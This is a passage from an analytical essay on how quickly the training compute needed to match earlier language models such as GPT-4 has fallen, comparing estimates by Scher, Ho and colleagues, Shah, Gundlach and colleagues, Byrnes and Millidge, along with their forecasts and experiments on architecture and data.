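The median gain is 16× a year, which halves the required compute about every three months. Scher also averaged the slopes using weights he chose, giving more weight to lines with many record-setting models and none to lines for scores of 50 and above. That average is 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×, and it halves the required compute every two months.

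The 60× figure is a weighted average that falls to about 25× without the line for a score of 45. That line's yearly rate of 30,000× is extrapolated from less than seven months, during which the fitted compute falls about 330-fold. The line starts with Grok 3, on which xAI used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less, but Scher points out that nobody's methods improved tenfold in that week.

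Errors in the compute estimates also tend to push the rate up. Underestimating a model's compute can give it a false record, while overestimating it usually just removes the model from the line. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year, partly because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Scher corrected the errors he found. He also repeated the analysis using only the estimates Epoch AI was most confident in, which gave a median of 13× and a weighted average of 47×, compared with 70× and 55× when he used every model with an estimate.

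The lines are less independent than they appear in the table, because a model that scores 45 also counts towards every lower score. One small, unusually good model can therefore steepen several lines at once.

Taking earlier research into account, Scher estimates catch-up at about 20× a year, lower than his headline figure, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

### The line that starts with GPT-4

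GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index, so the line for a score of 20 is the most relevant. Its slope of 0.93 means a gain of 8.6× a year, the lowest of any score that Scher gave weight. Over the 28 months from GPT-4's release to July 2025, that compounds to about 150×. A constant gain of 3× a year would have given 13×.

A 150-fold reduction from 2.1e25 FLOP leaves about 1.4e23 FLOP, and extending the trend to the end of 2025 gives about 5e22. The higher averages give implausible results when applied to GPT-4. At 16× a year, 9e21 FLOP would have been enough to match it by the end of 2025, about a ninth of what Meta used to train its smallest Llama 2 model. At 57× a year, 2.5e20 FLOP would have been enough, which is less than Porian and colleagues used for one set of small academic experiments. These averages come largely from scores that GPT-4 never reached and from periods of less than a year.

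The line for a score of 20 has eight record-setters. GPT-4 is the first, and the last dates from 15 July 2025, when the South Korean company LG released its EXAONE 4.0 models. This last record-setter is almost certainly the smallest EXAONE 4.0 model, with 1.2 billion parameters, because it also helped to set the line for a score of 25. Training a model of that size on 10 to 20 trillion tokens would take 7e22 to 1.4e23 FLOP, or 150 to 290 times less than GPT-4. That agrees with the fitted line, but the model would be unlikely to match GPT-4 on every benchmark in a broad set. Such a small model probably has weak factual recall, which high marks in mathematics can offset in an average.

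Scher tested each line by leaving out one model at a time and working out the record-setters again. For a score of 20, the yearly gain ranged from 7.8× to 33×. The line for a score of 10, which has only three record-setters, was less stable, ranging from 1.2× to about ten million×. When he used only the most confident compute estimates, which excluded GPT-4, the line for a score of 20 began with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and gave 40× a year.

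The lines for lower scores are poor guides to GPT-4. It is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. Scher thinks it probably was the first to pass 20, but it may not have been the first to pass 10 or 15, because some earlier models lacked compute estimates or scores. It was not the first to pass 5, because GPT-3.5 Turbo came out earlier and scored 8.3. Epoch AI had no compute estimate for that model. Some scores for older models were also provisional estimates by Artificial Analysis rather than test results, and Scher did not know how the company had made them. Using only data from July 2024 onward, when most scores came from tests, gave a median of 17×, close to the original.

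### Two Qwen models seven months apart

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, both among the most compute-efficient of their time. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. With 10% added for post-training, its compute comes to 8.6e24 FLOP. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months later. Scher puts its compute at 7.8e23 FLOP, slightly above the range calculated earlier from its active parameters.

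The newer model scored higher with an eleventh of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed for a given score would fall by a factor of 46 in a year, and the true rate would be higher still because the newer model is better. With a gain of 3× a year, the compute needed would only have halved in the time between the two models.

Part of the improvement comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B reasoning before it answers, which takes about seven times as many tokens. But reasoning can't explain all of it, because Scher also compared the base models (the versions before instruction tuning and reasoning training) and found them very close, even though the newer one used far less compute.

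This is good evidence that a developer can cut training compute tenfold in well under a year, but weaker evidence of a lasting rate. Scher chose the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient. Alibaba was also improving on its own work and could use the older model to help train the newer one. The larger of the two models used nearly half as much compute as GPT-4, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much could be saved over the whole period since 2023.

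### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind took a more statistical route and got lower central estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that had taken different tests. They gave each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b, on the same scale, and fitted

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

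where α_b controls how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need not share a test, as long as other models' results connect the tests they took.

The zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, whose α is fixed at 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so the formula predicts a WinoGrande score of about 83%. GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. A single number leaves out some differences between models. Claude models, for example, do better at coding and worse at image tasks than their overall capability would suggest.

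To estimate efficiency, Ho and colleagues related capability to training compute F with

C_m = k × ln F + b.

Here k is the benefit of more compute with the method unchanged, and b now measures how good the method is. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

They estimated k from three families of Llama models, with four models in each. Meta used much the same methods and data for every size within a family, so differences in capability should come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives their main estimate of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

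This number is very sensitive to k, which appears inside an exponential. If Δb stays at 0.297, lowering k from 0.20 (the value for Llama 2) to 0.12 (the value for Llama 3.1) raises the yearly gain from 4.4× to 12×. But changing k also changes the estimate of b for every model. With that included, the yearly gain is 4× using the Llama 2 value and 20× using the Llama 3.1 value. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 models gained so little from extra compute and were more suspicious of that result, but they had no strong reason to exclude it.

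The table shows their main estimate and the alternatives.

| Method | Yearly gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| k from the Llama families, most efficient models | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Main method with distilled models and the Qwen 2.5 family added | 5× | 2× to 40× |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
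| k from all models, most efficient models | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Direct comparison at similar capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |

Taking k from all models makes the estimate too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from methods. The single regression accounts for release date but, like Ho's 2024 study, can't cleanly separate the effect of date from the effect of scale. The narrow intervals in some rows reflect the fit of a particular formula and omit uncertainty about which formula to use.

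The last row uses nearly the same method as Scher. It groups models into bands 0.3 units wide and tracks the least compute used in each. The band from 1.4 to 1.7, which contains GPT-4, has 12 models and gives 10× a year, close to Scher's 8.6×. But moving the band down by a third of its width, to 1.3 to 1.6, raises the estimate to 300× a year.

Ho and colleagues considered this direct comparison of models unreliable and put it in an appendix. They give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. Scher thought the direct comparison should have been their main method, because it uses more models and fewer assumptions than their main estimate, which relies on 12 Llama models for k. Both criticisms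 seem fair, and neither method can determine the rate much more precisely than to within a factor of ten.

### Ho's estimate after both studies

Ho had seen both sets of results when he settled on 10× a year in February 2026. His guess equals the median of the direct comparison in his own paper and is half of Scher's overall estimate. His 80% interval of 2× to 50× has the same lower end as Scher's but a much lower upper end. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he objected that fitting lines to a handful of models sometimes gives absurd rates, though he thought the median across many lines was more useful. He also noted that all these studies have a gap on post-training because developers publish too little about how much compute it takes.

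Ho was uneasy about how high his own estimate was. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a steady 10× a year would mean about a millionfold gain in efficiency between them, which seemed crazy to him given how similar their designs are. This casts more doubt on 10× as a long-run average than on 10× since GPT-4, because progress may have sped up.

The models known to have matched GPT-4 suggest a rate at or somewhat below Ho's central guess. The compute savings estimated earlier work out to between 5.3× and 6.5× a year for gpt-oss-20b and between 5× and 10× a year for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models far outscore GPT-4 on hard reasoning tests, so the true rate could be higher.

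### Shah's objections to the fast estimate

The most detailed criticism of Scher's result came from Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper. He first argued that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. He said their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily match them with far less compute. He thought Scher should report separate rates for catching up with models like these and with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

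Scher reran the analysis without both models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he thought the drop was significant for removing only two models and was probably due to Grok 3 alone. He preferred the median because a few extreme models affect it less. He also noticed that the tiny EXAONE model was important to the line for a score of 25, and he did not know how it had scored so well.

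Shah's suggestion of separate rates still looks useful for GPT-4. GPT-4's own line gives 8.6× a year, while the lines that start with Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 give 210× and 30,000×. Inefficient starting points don't fully explain the high rates, because the lines for scores of 30, 35 and 40 apparently start with DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which were efficient for their time, and still give 17× to 26× a year. These three lines cover less than nine months, when many developers were adopting reasoning training, so they may reflect a single jump rather than a lasting rate.

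Shah's other main objection was to the spread of the results. Scher's method can't give a gain below 1×, because the least compute used so far to reach a given score can't rise. Depending on the score and the choice of data, the gains ranged from 1.15× to about 30,000×, and to more than 10^16 when Grok 4 was included. Shah thought this showed that the method was unreliable, regardless of the number of models. Scher replied that the spread ruled out confidence in any exact number, but that even the low results were mostly above the 3× a year he had previously believed. He now put the gain at about 10× to 30× a year, which Shah accepted.

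Shah still thought Scher's figures were too high as a measure of better methods, partly because newer models are more likely to have had reasoning training and tuning for the benchmarks. Scher said his figures might also be biased because he had left out closed models without good compute estimates. One was OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, so including it would have made the line for that level less steep. Shah expected such omissions to lower the estimated rate more often than they raised it. By the end, both agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up.

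### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher offered to bet on his estimate. Shah declined, saying that the stakes would have to be six or seven figures to be worth the time needed to arrange and settle a bet, but he gave his own forecast. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index when it was released in September 2025 and took about 3.8e24 FLOP to train. Each predicted the least compute that anyone would have used to train a model scoring at least 65 by 29 September 2026.

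| | Scher | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 1.9e23 FLOP | 3e23 FLOP |
| 80% interval | 1.9e22 to 1.9e24 FLOP | 6e22 to 1e24 FLOP |
| Saving in one year | 20× (2× to 200×) | 13× (4× to 63×) |

The forecasts are close despite the long argument. A 3× saving would have left the compute requirement at about 1.3e24 FLOP, inside Scher's interval but outside Shah's. Shah added that the forecast target would tend to overstate progress in methods, so his forecast was not his estimate of that progress.

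Neither forecast can be scored as written, because Artificial Analysis changed the index within weeks. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 had dropped three benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, and added harder tests of professional work and physics. The best models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, so no model reached 65. Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026) gave DeepSeek V3.2, the full release after the experimental one, a score of 42. A score of 42 on version 4.0 is therefore a rough substitute for the original 65.

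Even that substitute lasted only until June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to tasks in which a model works through many steps with tools. In early August, Artificial Analysis reported that the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, still below 65. In September, less than four weeks before the forecasts came due, Artificial Analysis also dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the later version 5.0.1, which has nine evaluations, many of them long office, coding or science tasks. Sebastian Raschka, who tracks the index, warns that scores from different versions may differ because of the tests as well as the models.

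Willison reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from August 2026, scored 52, just one point less than a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. That alone doesn't support the forecasts, because a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. If all 27 billion parameters are active, the compute in Scher's central forecast would be enough for only about 1.2 trillion training tokens, and the compute in Shah's for about 1.9 trillion. Alibaba had already used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5-72B. With that many, Qwen 3.8 27B would have taken 2.9e24 FLOP, which is only slightly less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took and above the top of both forecasts' intervals.

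A model with about 3 billion active parameters would be a better candidate. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7e23 FLOP, which is between the two central forecasts. To settle the question, someone would have to run the September 2025 version of the index on the small models of 2026 and find out how much compute they took to train.

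## The case that a few architecture changes matter, and mostly at large scale

Language models are built in much the same way as in 2019, which makes efficiency gains of 3× or 10× a year hard to explain. To find the source of the gains, Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, trained small models with and without the best-known improvements. They reported in November 2025 that most of these save little compute. Nearly all the measured progress seemed to come from two changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and the move from the Kaplan training recommendations to the Chinchilla ones. Both save more compute as training runs get larger.

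GPT-4 was already a transformer and, if the leaks are right, its balance of model size and training data was close to what the Chinchilla paper recommended. So neither the switch to transformers nor Chinchilla scaling can explain how later models matched GPT-4 with less compute.

### How the main changes save compute

An LSTM compresses all earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, made up of a key and a value. Its attention layers compare the current token with the keys to find the relevant records, then draw on the content stored in those records' values. Many attention "heads" do this in parallel.

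With long texts, the stored keys and values fill so much memory that the chip can be waiting for data most of the time. Multi-query attention, from 2019, makes all the heads share one set of keys and values, which lowers quality somewhat. Grouped-query attention gives each group of heads its own set. Latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, stores the keys and values in compressed form and expands them when needed. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes writes that these later versions recover most of the lost quality while still using little memory. He thinks they are very important for long texts but found no figure for the compute they save. Much of their benefit is lower memory use, which a count of training FLOP would probably not measure.

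Following the Chinchilla advice saves compute by avoiding the oversized models that Kaplan's advice leads to. A mixture of experts saves compute by giving a model more room to store what it learns without increasing the computation per token.

The other changes are smaller adjustments:

- Rotary position encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that depends on each token's position, so that the comparison reflects how far apart two tokens are.
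- SwiGLU is a type of layer in which one set of numbers controls how much of another set passes through.
- Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network to keep training stable. Newer models do this before each block of layers instead of after it, often with a simplified method called RMSNorm.
- The optimiser decides how to change the parameters after each batch of text. Plain gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all of them, while AdamW adapts the step for each parameter. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once and evens out the update, so that a few directions don't dominate it.
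- Low-precision arithmetic uses fewer bits for each number, which makes calculations faster but doesn't reduce the FLOP count.

| Change | Saving in training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer instead of LSTM | 6.3× at 1e15 FLOP, 26× at 3e16 | experiment |
| Chinchilla instead of Kaplan training | 3.7× at 1.3e22 FLOP, 9.4× at 2e23 | formula |
| Mixture of experts instead of dense | about 2×, possibly much more | published comparisons |
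| Normalising before each block instead of after | 1.87× | experiment |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.87× | experiment |
| Muon | about 2× | an online commenter's figure |
| Rotary instead of the original position encoding | 1.44× | experiment |
| SwiGLU instead of the older GeLU | 1.17× | experiment |
| RMSNorm instead of the older layer normalisation | 1.09× | experiment |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× | experiment |
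| 8-bit arithmetic | none in FLOP, up to 2× in speed | chip specification |

Gundlach and colleagues ran the experiments, and other groups got different results for the same changes. For rotary encoding, one group found a gain of 1.7× and another found 1.1× to 1.3×.

The mixture-of-experts figure is the least settled. Gundlach and colleagues based their 2× estimate on several published comparisons, most of which suggested a gain of that size or smaller. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other papers with much higher estimates, 7× at 1e22 FLOP and 20× at 1e20. Both papers found that the gain grows with compute, but the higher estimate is for the smaller budget, so they disagree about the gain's size.

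### The ablations

The smaller factors come from ablations, in which researchers revert one part of a model to an older version and measure how much worse the model performs. Gundlach and colleagues used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

They also built a "Retro Transformer", in which the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule were all reverted to older versions. If the gains from each change multiplied, the modern version would be 3.4 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured advantage was only 1.33 times. The measured figure comes from comparing lines fitted to models of several sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 times, so the shortfall may be smaller than it looks.

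Multiplying the separate gains also overstates the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM. It predicts 16.7×, but the measured advantage was 6.3×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this happens because the parts of a design suit each other. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so testing it in the modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

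The total gain at this scale is therefore under 10×. They then added rough estimates from other papers: 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenisers. Byrnes thinks the tokeniser figure is too high, because it seems to come from using an English-only tokeniser on text in many languages. Even with that figure, all the gains multiply to only 60×, compared with the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues projected for 2012 to 2023.

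### The scaling runs

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor of more than 350 by training transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million, at eight sizes each. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a straight line to each design's results on logarithmic axes. The lines for modern and retro transformers were nearly parallel, as were those for transformers trained with AdamW and with SGD. The LSTM's line was shallower, so its disadvantage grew from 6.3× at 1e15 FLOP to 26× at 3e16.

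They extended these lines to 1.3e22 FLOP and 2e23 FLOP, which they took as the frontier budgets of 2023 and 2025. These budgets follow a trend fitted to many notable models and are far below the largest training runs. GPT-4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as their 2023 budget.

| | 2023 budget, 1.3e22 FLOP | 2025 budget, 2e23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan-style transformer | 725× | 846× |
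| Kaplan to Chinchilla training | 3.7× | 9.4× |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 2.7× |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× |
| Share due to the two large changes | 89% | 91% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues gave a 2023 total of 6,930× and a share of close to 90% when they presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the Chinchilla gain by assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct and working out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice. Their formula gives almost no waste at 1e19 FLOP and about 1.2× at 1e20, which helps explain why Kaplan's mistake wasn't corrected until 2022. But it uses faulty constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the gain at 2e23 FLOP falls from 9.4× to about 4.8×. The total of 21,400×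 wouldn't change, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the whole gap between LSTMs and well-trained transformers and then divided it in two. A smaller Chinchilla gain therefore means a larger one for the transformer.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Anson Ho, whose own estimate this work reinterprets, finds it fairly persuasive, with reservations. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he notes that the experiments covered 1e13 to 1e18 FLOP, so reaching 1e23 means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. For the LSTMs, whose runs all stayed under 1e17, the gap is at least six. He adds that whether a change's benefit depends on scale may itself depend on the scale at which researchers test it. He is also wary of relying on one paper, especially one with no experiments on better data or post-training.

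Even the 26× figure may be partly an extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 11.2 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 3e16 FLOP by the 6ND rule. If a transformer needs 3e16 FLOP to reach the loss used in that comparison, an LSTM would need 26 times as much, or about 8e17 FLOP, which is far more than any of the LSTMs was trained with.

A small error in the LSTM's slope would change the result greatly. The transformer's reported slope is 0.094, and the two measured gaps imply a slope of about 0.067 for the LSTM. The table varies only the LSTM's slope, holding fixed the transformer's slope and the 6.3× gap at 1e15 FLOP.

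| LSTM slope | Transformer's lead at 3e16 FLOP | Transformer's lead at 1e23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.067 | 25× | 10,500× |
| 0.070 | 20× | 3,500× |
| 0.075 | 15× | 670× |
| 0.080 | 11× | 160× |

The first row roughly reproduces the published result, which includes a further factor of 2 for mixture of experts. Slopes of 0.067 and 0.075 produce reducible losses that differ by less than 3% over a thirtyfold range of compute, but the leads extrapolated from them at 1e23 FLOP differ by a factor of 16.

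Better tuning of the transformer could plausibly have produced an error of that size. Researchers had spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found little published advice on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate equally carefully for both designs, but accept that better settings might make the LSTM's line steeper.

The transformer's lead may be larger than they estimate, because all their models processed passages of only 128 tokens. Kaplan's group had found that transformers gain most over LSTMs on tokens late in a long passage, so the gap might have widened faster with longer passages.

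One outside comparison suggests the extrapolation is somewhat too high. The extrapolation puts the transformer's lead at about 91× for 2017 budgets, while another group estimated 20× to 50× at around 1e19 FLOP. These estimates agree reasonably well, but the comparison tests only the beginning of the extrapolation.

Gundlach and colleagues also note that their figure of 6,930× is within a factor of 3.2 of the 22,000× from Ho and colleagues. Even an exact match would be a poor test, because Ho and colleagues doubt their own figure.

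One of Byrnes's readers doubted that growing scale had biased the fit by Ho and colleagues, because the fit compares models of similar size from different years. But the reader conceded that the data don't separate size from date well.

### Why the rate depends on the reference model

If developers had invented nothing after 2023 and only made their training runs larger, their models would still seem to become more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this apparent progress at about 63% a year for modern mixture-of-experts transformers. The same models would always be 2× more efficient than dense transformers, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline would be zero.

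The answer changes if the baseline is a transformer trained on Kaplan's advice. By the formula above, the advantage of Chinchilla training over that baseline grows from 3.7× at the 2023 budget to 9.4× at the 2025 budget. That looks like progress of 1.6× a year, although Chinchilla training dates from 2022.

Holding compute fixed also lowers the rate of efficiency gains. Forethought reports that the total gain by 2025 falls from 21,400× to 155× for models trained with 1e18 FLOP. Over 2017 to 2025, this means efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Most of the 155× comes from replacing the LSTM, so progress at that scale since the first transformers has been even slower than that, by a wide margin.

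A rate of 3× a year measured from the models of 2012 therefore may not hold from GPT-4 onward. Matching GPT-4 requires methods that improve on a large, well-trained transformer.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides evidence about improvements to transformers alone. Since 2024, contestants have competed to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million active parameters, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The training data stay the same, so faster times can't come from better data.

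In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used AI models to estimate each record-holder's training FLOP from the contest's logs. Nearly all the speedup came from using fewer FLOP. Everything else, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed only about 1.1×, but the starting program was already well optimised, so there was little room for such gains.

He puts the rate of progress at 1.61× a year by spreading a total gain of roughly 30× over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026. The contest had run for only about two years, and over two years the same gain would be more than 5× a year. Using seven years makes sense for ideas that contestants took from earlier research, but less for any they came up with themselves.

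Gundlach notes that 1.61× is suspiciously close to the 1.58× a year that the MIT experiments imply for models of about 1e18 FLOP. He gets 1.58× by spreading the 155× gain over 2012 to 2023. The match depends partly on those dates, because spreading the same gain over 2017 to 2025, as Forethought does, would give about 1.9× a year.

For 2019 to 2023, the MIT experiments predict a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach thinks contestants may have tuned their programs too closely to this one task, but also that his group's experiments probably missed some innovations. The gains were only slightly smaller in a version of the contest with a larger model, but the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale.

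### Nanochat and the factor of 600

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that his nanochat program can train a model that matches the largest GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks in three hours on eight H100s, for $73. He estimated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the original in 2019, using 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. The cost has therefore fallen about 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months.

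Byrnes suggested how this might divide up:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better training data | 8× |

He offered this as a plausibility check and didn't test it. Only learning algorithms and data reduce the FLOP count, so his split implies a 40-fold fall in training compute. A rough count gives a slightly smaller fall, of 21 to 35 times. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and, by Karpathy's account, trained on about 100 billion tokens including repeats, which comes to 9e20 FLOP. Three hours on eight H100s at 30 to 50% utilisation comes to 2.6e19 to 4.3e19 FLOP. A 40-fold fall is still possible because the number of times GPT-2 went through its training text is uncertain.

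If Byrnes is right about the 5×, learning algorithms improved by only about 1.26× a year over the period. The rest of the fall in cost would have come from cheaper chips, better use of them and better training text.

### Byrnes's tally and the replies

Byrnes's estimate of less than 10× since 2018 excludes the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He allows up to 3× for mixture of experts (including DeepSeek's refinements), less than 1.5× for the five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2× for everything they left out. Multiplied together, these figures give 9×, or roughly 30% a year. His first draft put the total at 3× to 5×, but he raised it after readers objected.

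The most detailed objection came from a reader who said the MIT group had tested only a handful of the field's innovations. The reader listed more than a dozen others in DeepSeek's models and the Chinese model Kimi K2, including latent attention, finer-grained experts, training the model to predict several tokens at once, and a version of Muon. The reader also supplied the 2× figure for Muon, which would use up Byrnes's whole allowance for omitted changes. A co-author replied that the study covered only 2012 to mid-2023, the same period as Ho and colleagues, and that the group considers several of the later methods important.

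The reader also compared three families of models on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of two families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, even though it followed Kaplan's advice. The reader took this as evidence of a large gain from unpublished methods. Byrnes replied that data could explain it just as well, because Gopher's training collection contained about 20 times more text from books. The comparison can't separate the two explanations. It is also weak evidence about progress over time, because the more efficient model is the older one.

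Another reader argued that tests on tiny models could easily miss improvements that help only large ones, which would make Byrnes's tally too low. The evidence on mixture of experts gives this some support. If its gain grows to 7× or 20×, that change alone would account for most of his total or exceed it.

### What this leaves for models that matched GPT-4

With GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP, Kaplan's advice would have led OpenAI to train a model of about 11 trillion parameters on only 300 billion tokens. A model with Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens could have done as well with a 64th of the compute, or a 22nd according to the corrected constants. But if the leaks are right, GPT-4 already had this advantage.

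At Byrnes's rate of 30% a year, better learning algorithms would have cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 by only about 2.1× by the end of 2025, to 1e25 FLOP. The speedrun's rate of 1.61× a year gives a cut of 3.8×, to about 5.5e24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 had already beaten GPT-4 by the end of 2024 with 3.3e24 FLOP.

A more generous estimate assumes that GPT-4 had a basic mixture of experts but none of the other improvements in Byrnes's tally. Later developers could then have gained 1.5× from better mixtures of experts, 1.5× from the smaller design changes and 2× from everything else, or 4.5× in all. That would explain most of DeepSeek-V3's 6.4-fold saving, leaving a factor of 1.4 unexplained, or more after allowing for DeepSeek-V3 being the better model. gpt-oss-20b used 56 to 93 times less compute than GPT-4, so a factor of 12 to 21 would remain unexplained.

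Reasoning training could account for much of that remainder. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate, based on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH, that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a 10× increase in training compute. Their own experiments measure only how well a model predicts text, so they would miss this gain whatever its size.

The efficiency of Google's Gemma 3 27B is harder to explain through architecture. It is a dense model, so it lacks whatever advantage GPT-4 got from its mixture of experts, and it doesn't use long reasoning. It still beat GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond and in LMArena ratings with an estimated 3 to 13 times less compute. If a mixture of experts reduces compute by 2×, Google's other methods must have reduced it by 6 to 26×. The smaller design changes and omitted tricks in Byrnes's tally account for at most 3× of that, which leaves a factor of 2 to 9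 for better data, distillation and post-training.

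## The case that better data and distillation did most of the work

Architecture doesn't seem to explain how Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b matched GPT-4 with so little compute, and the obvious alternative explanation is training data. The AI researcher Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters call everything that growth in compute fails to explain "algorithmic progress", and that much of it is better data. Later experiments support him, at least for small models and web text. The effect is harder to measure at GPT-4's scale, partly because other models wrote many of the newer training texts, and those models also took compute to train.

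### Millidge's argument

Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3. Their architectures and training set-ups are nearly identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He thinks Llama 2 would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3, even with unlimited text of the same kind. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions resembling the benchmarks. Qwen3's datasets were also bigger, so some of its lead comes from using more compute.

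He likens this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over generations. A child whose parents have drilled them for an exam will beat an equally gifted child who has never encountered exams, even if neither has seen the questions. Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

Companies also spend heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI developers. The money pays for doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and for copies of websites where models can practise tasks. This spending shows that developers value such data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

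He acknowledges some real changes in method, mainly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and better "mid-training", a stage of training on selected text after the main run. Both also depend heavily on data. By 2025 he saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more. He says his case rests on experience and is "theoretically just vibes". He suggested testing it by training a 2022 model design and a 2025 one on data from each year, with the same compute.

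### Testing old and new designs on old and new data

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, comes close to the test Millidge proposed. The researchers chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and cover the architecture, optimiser and training settings. The datasets run from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered collection of web text.

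The researchers trained models on combinations of older and newer datasets and recipes, using budgets of 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP and choosing the best model size for each. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever dataset resembled that text. At 1e19 FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

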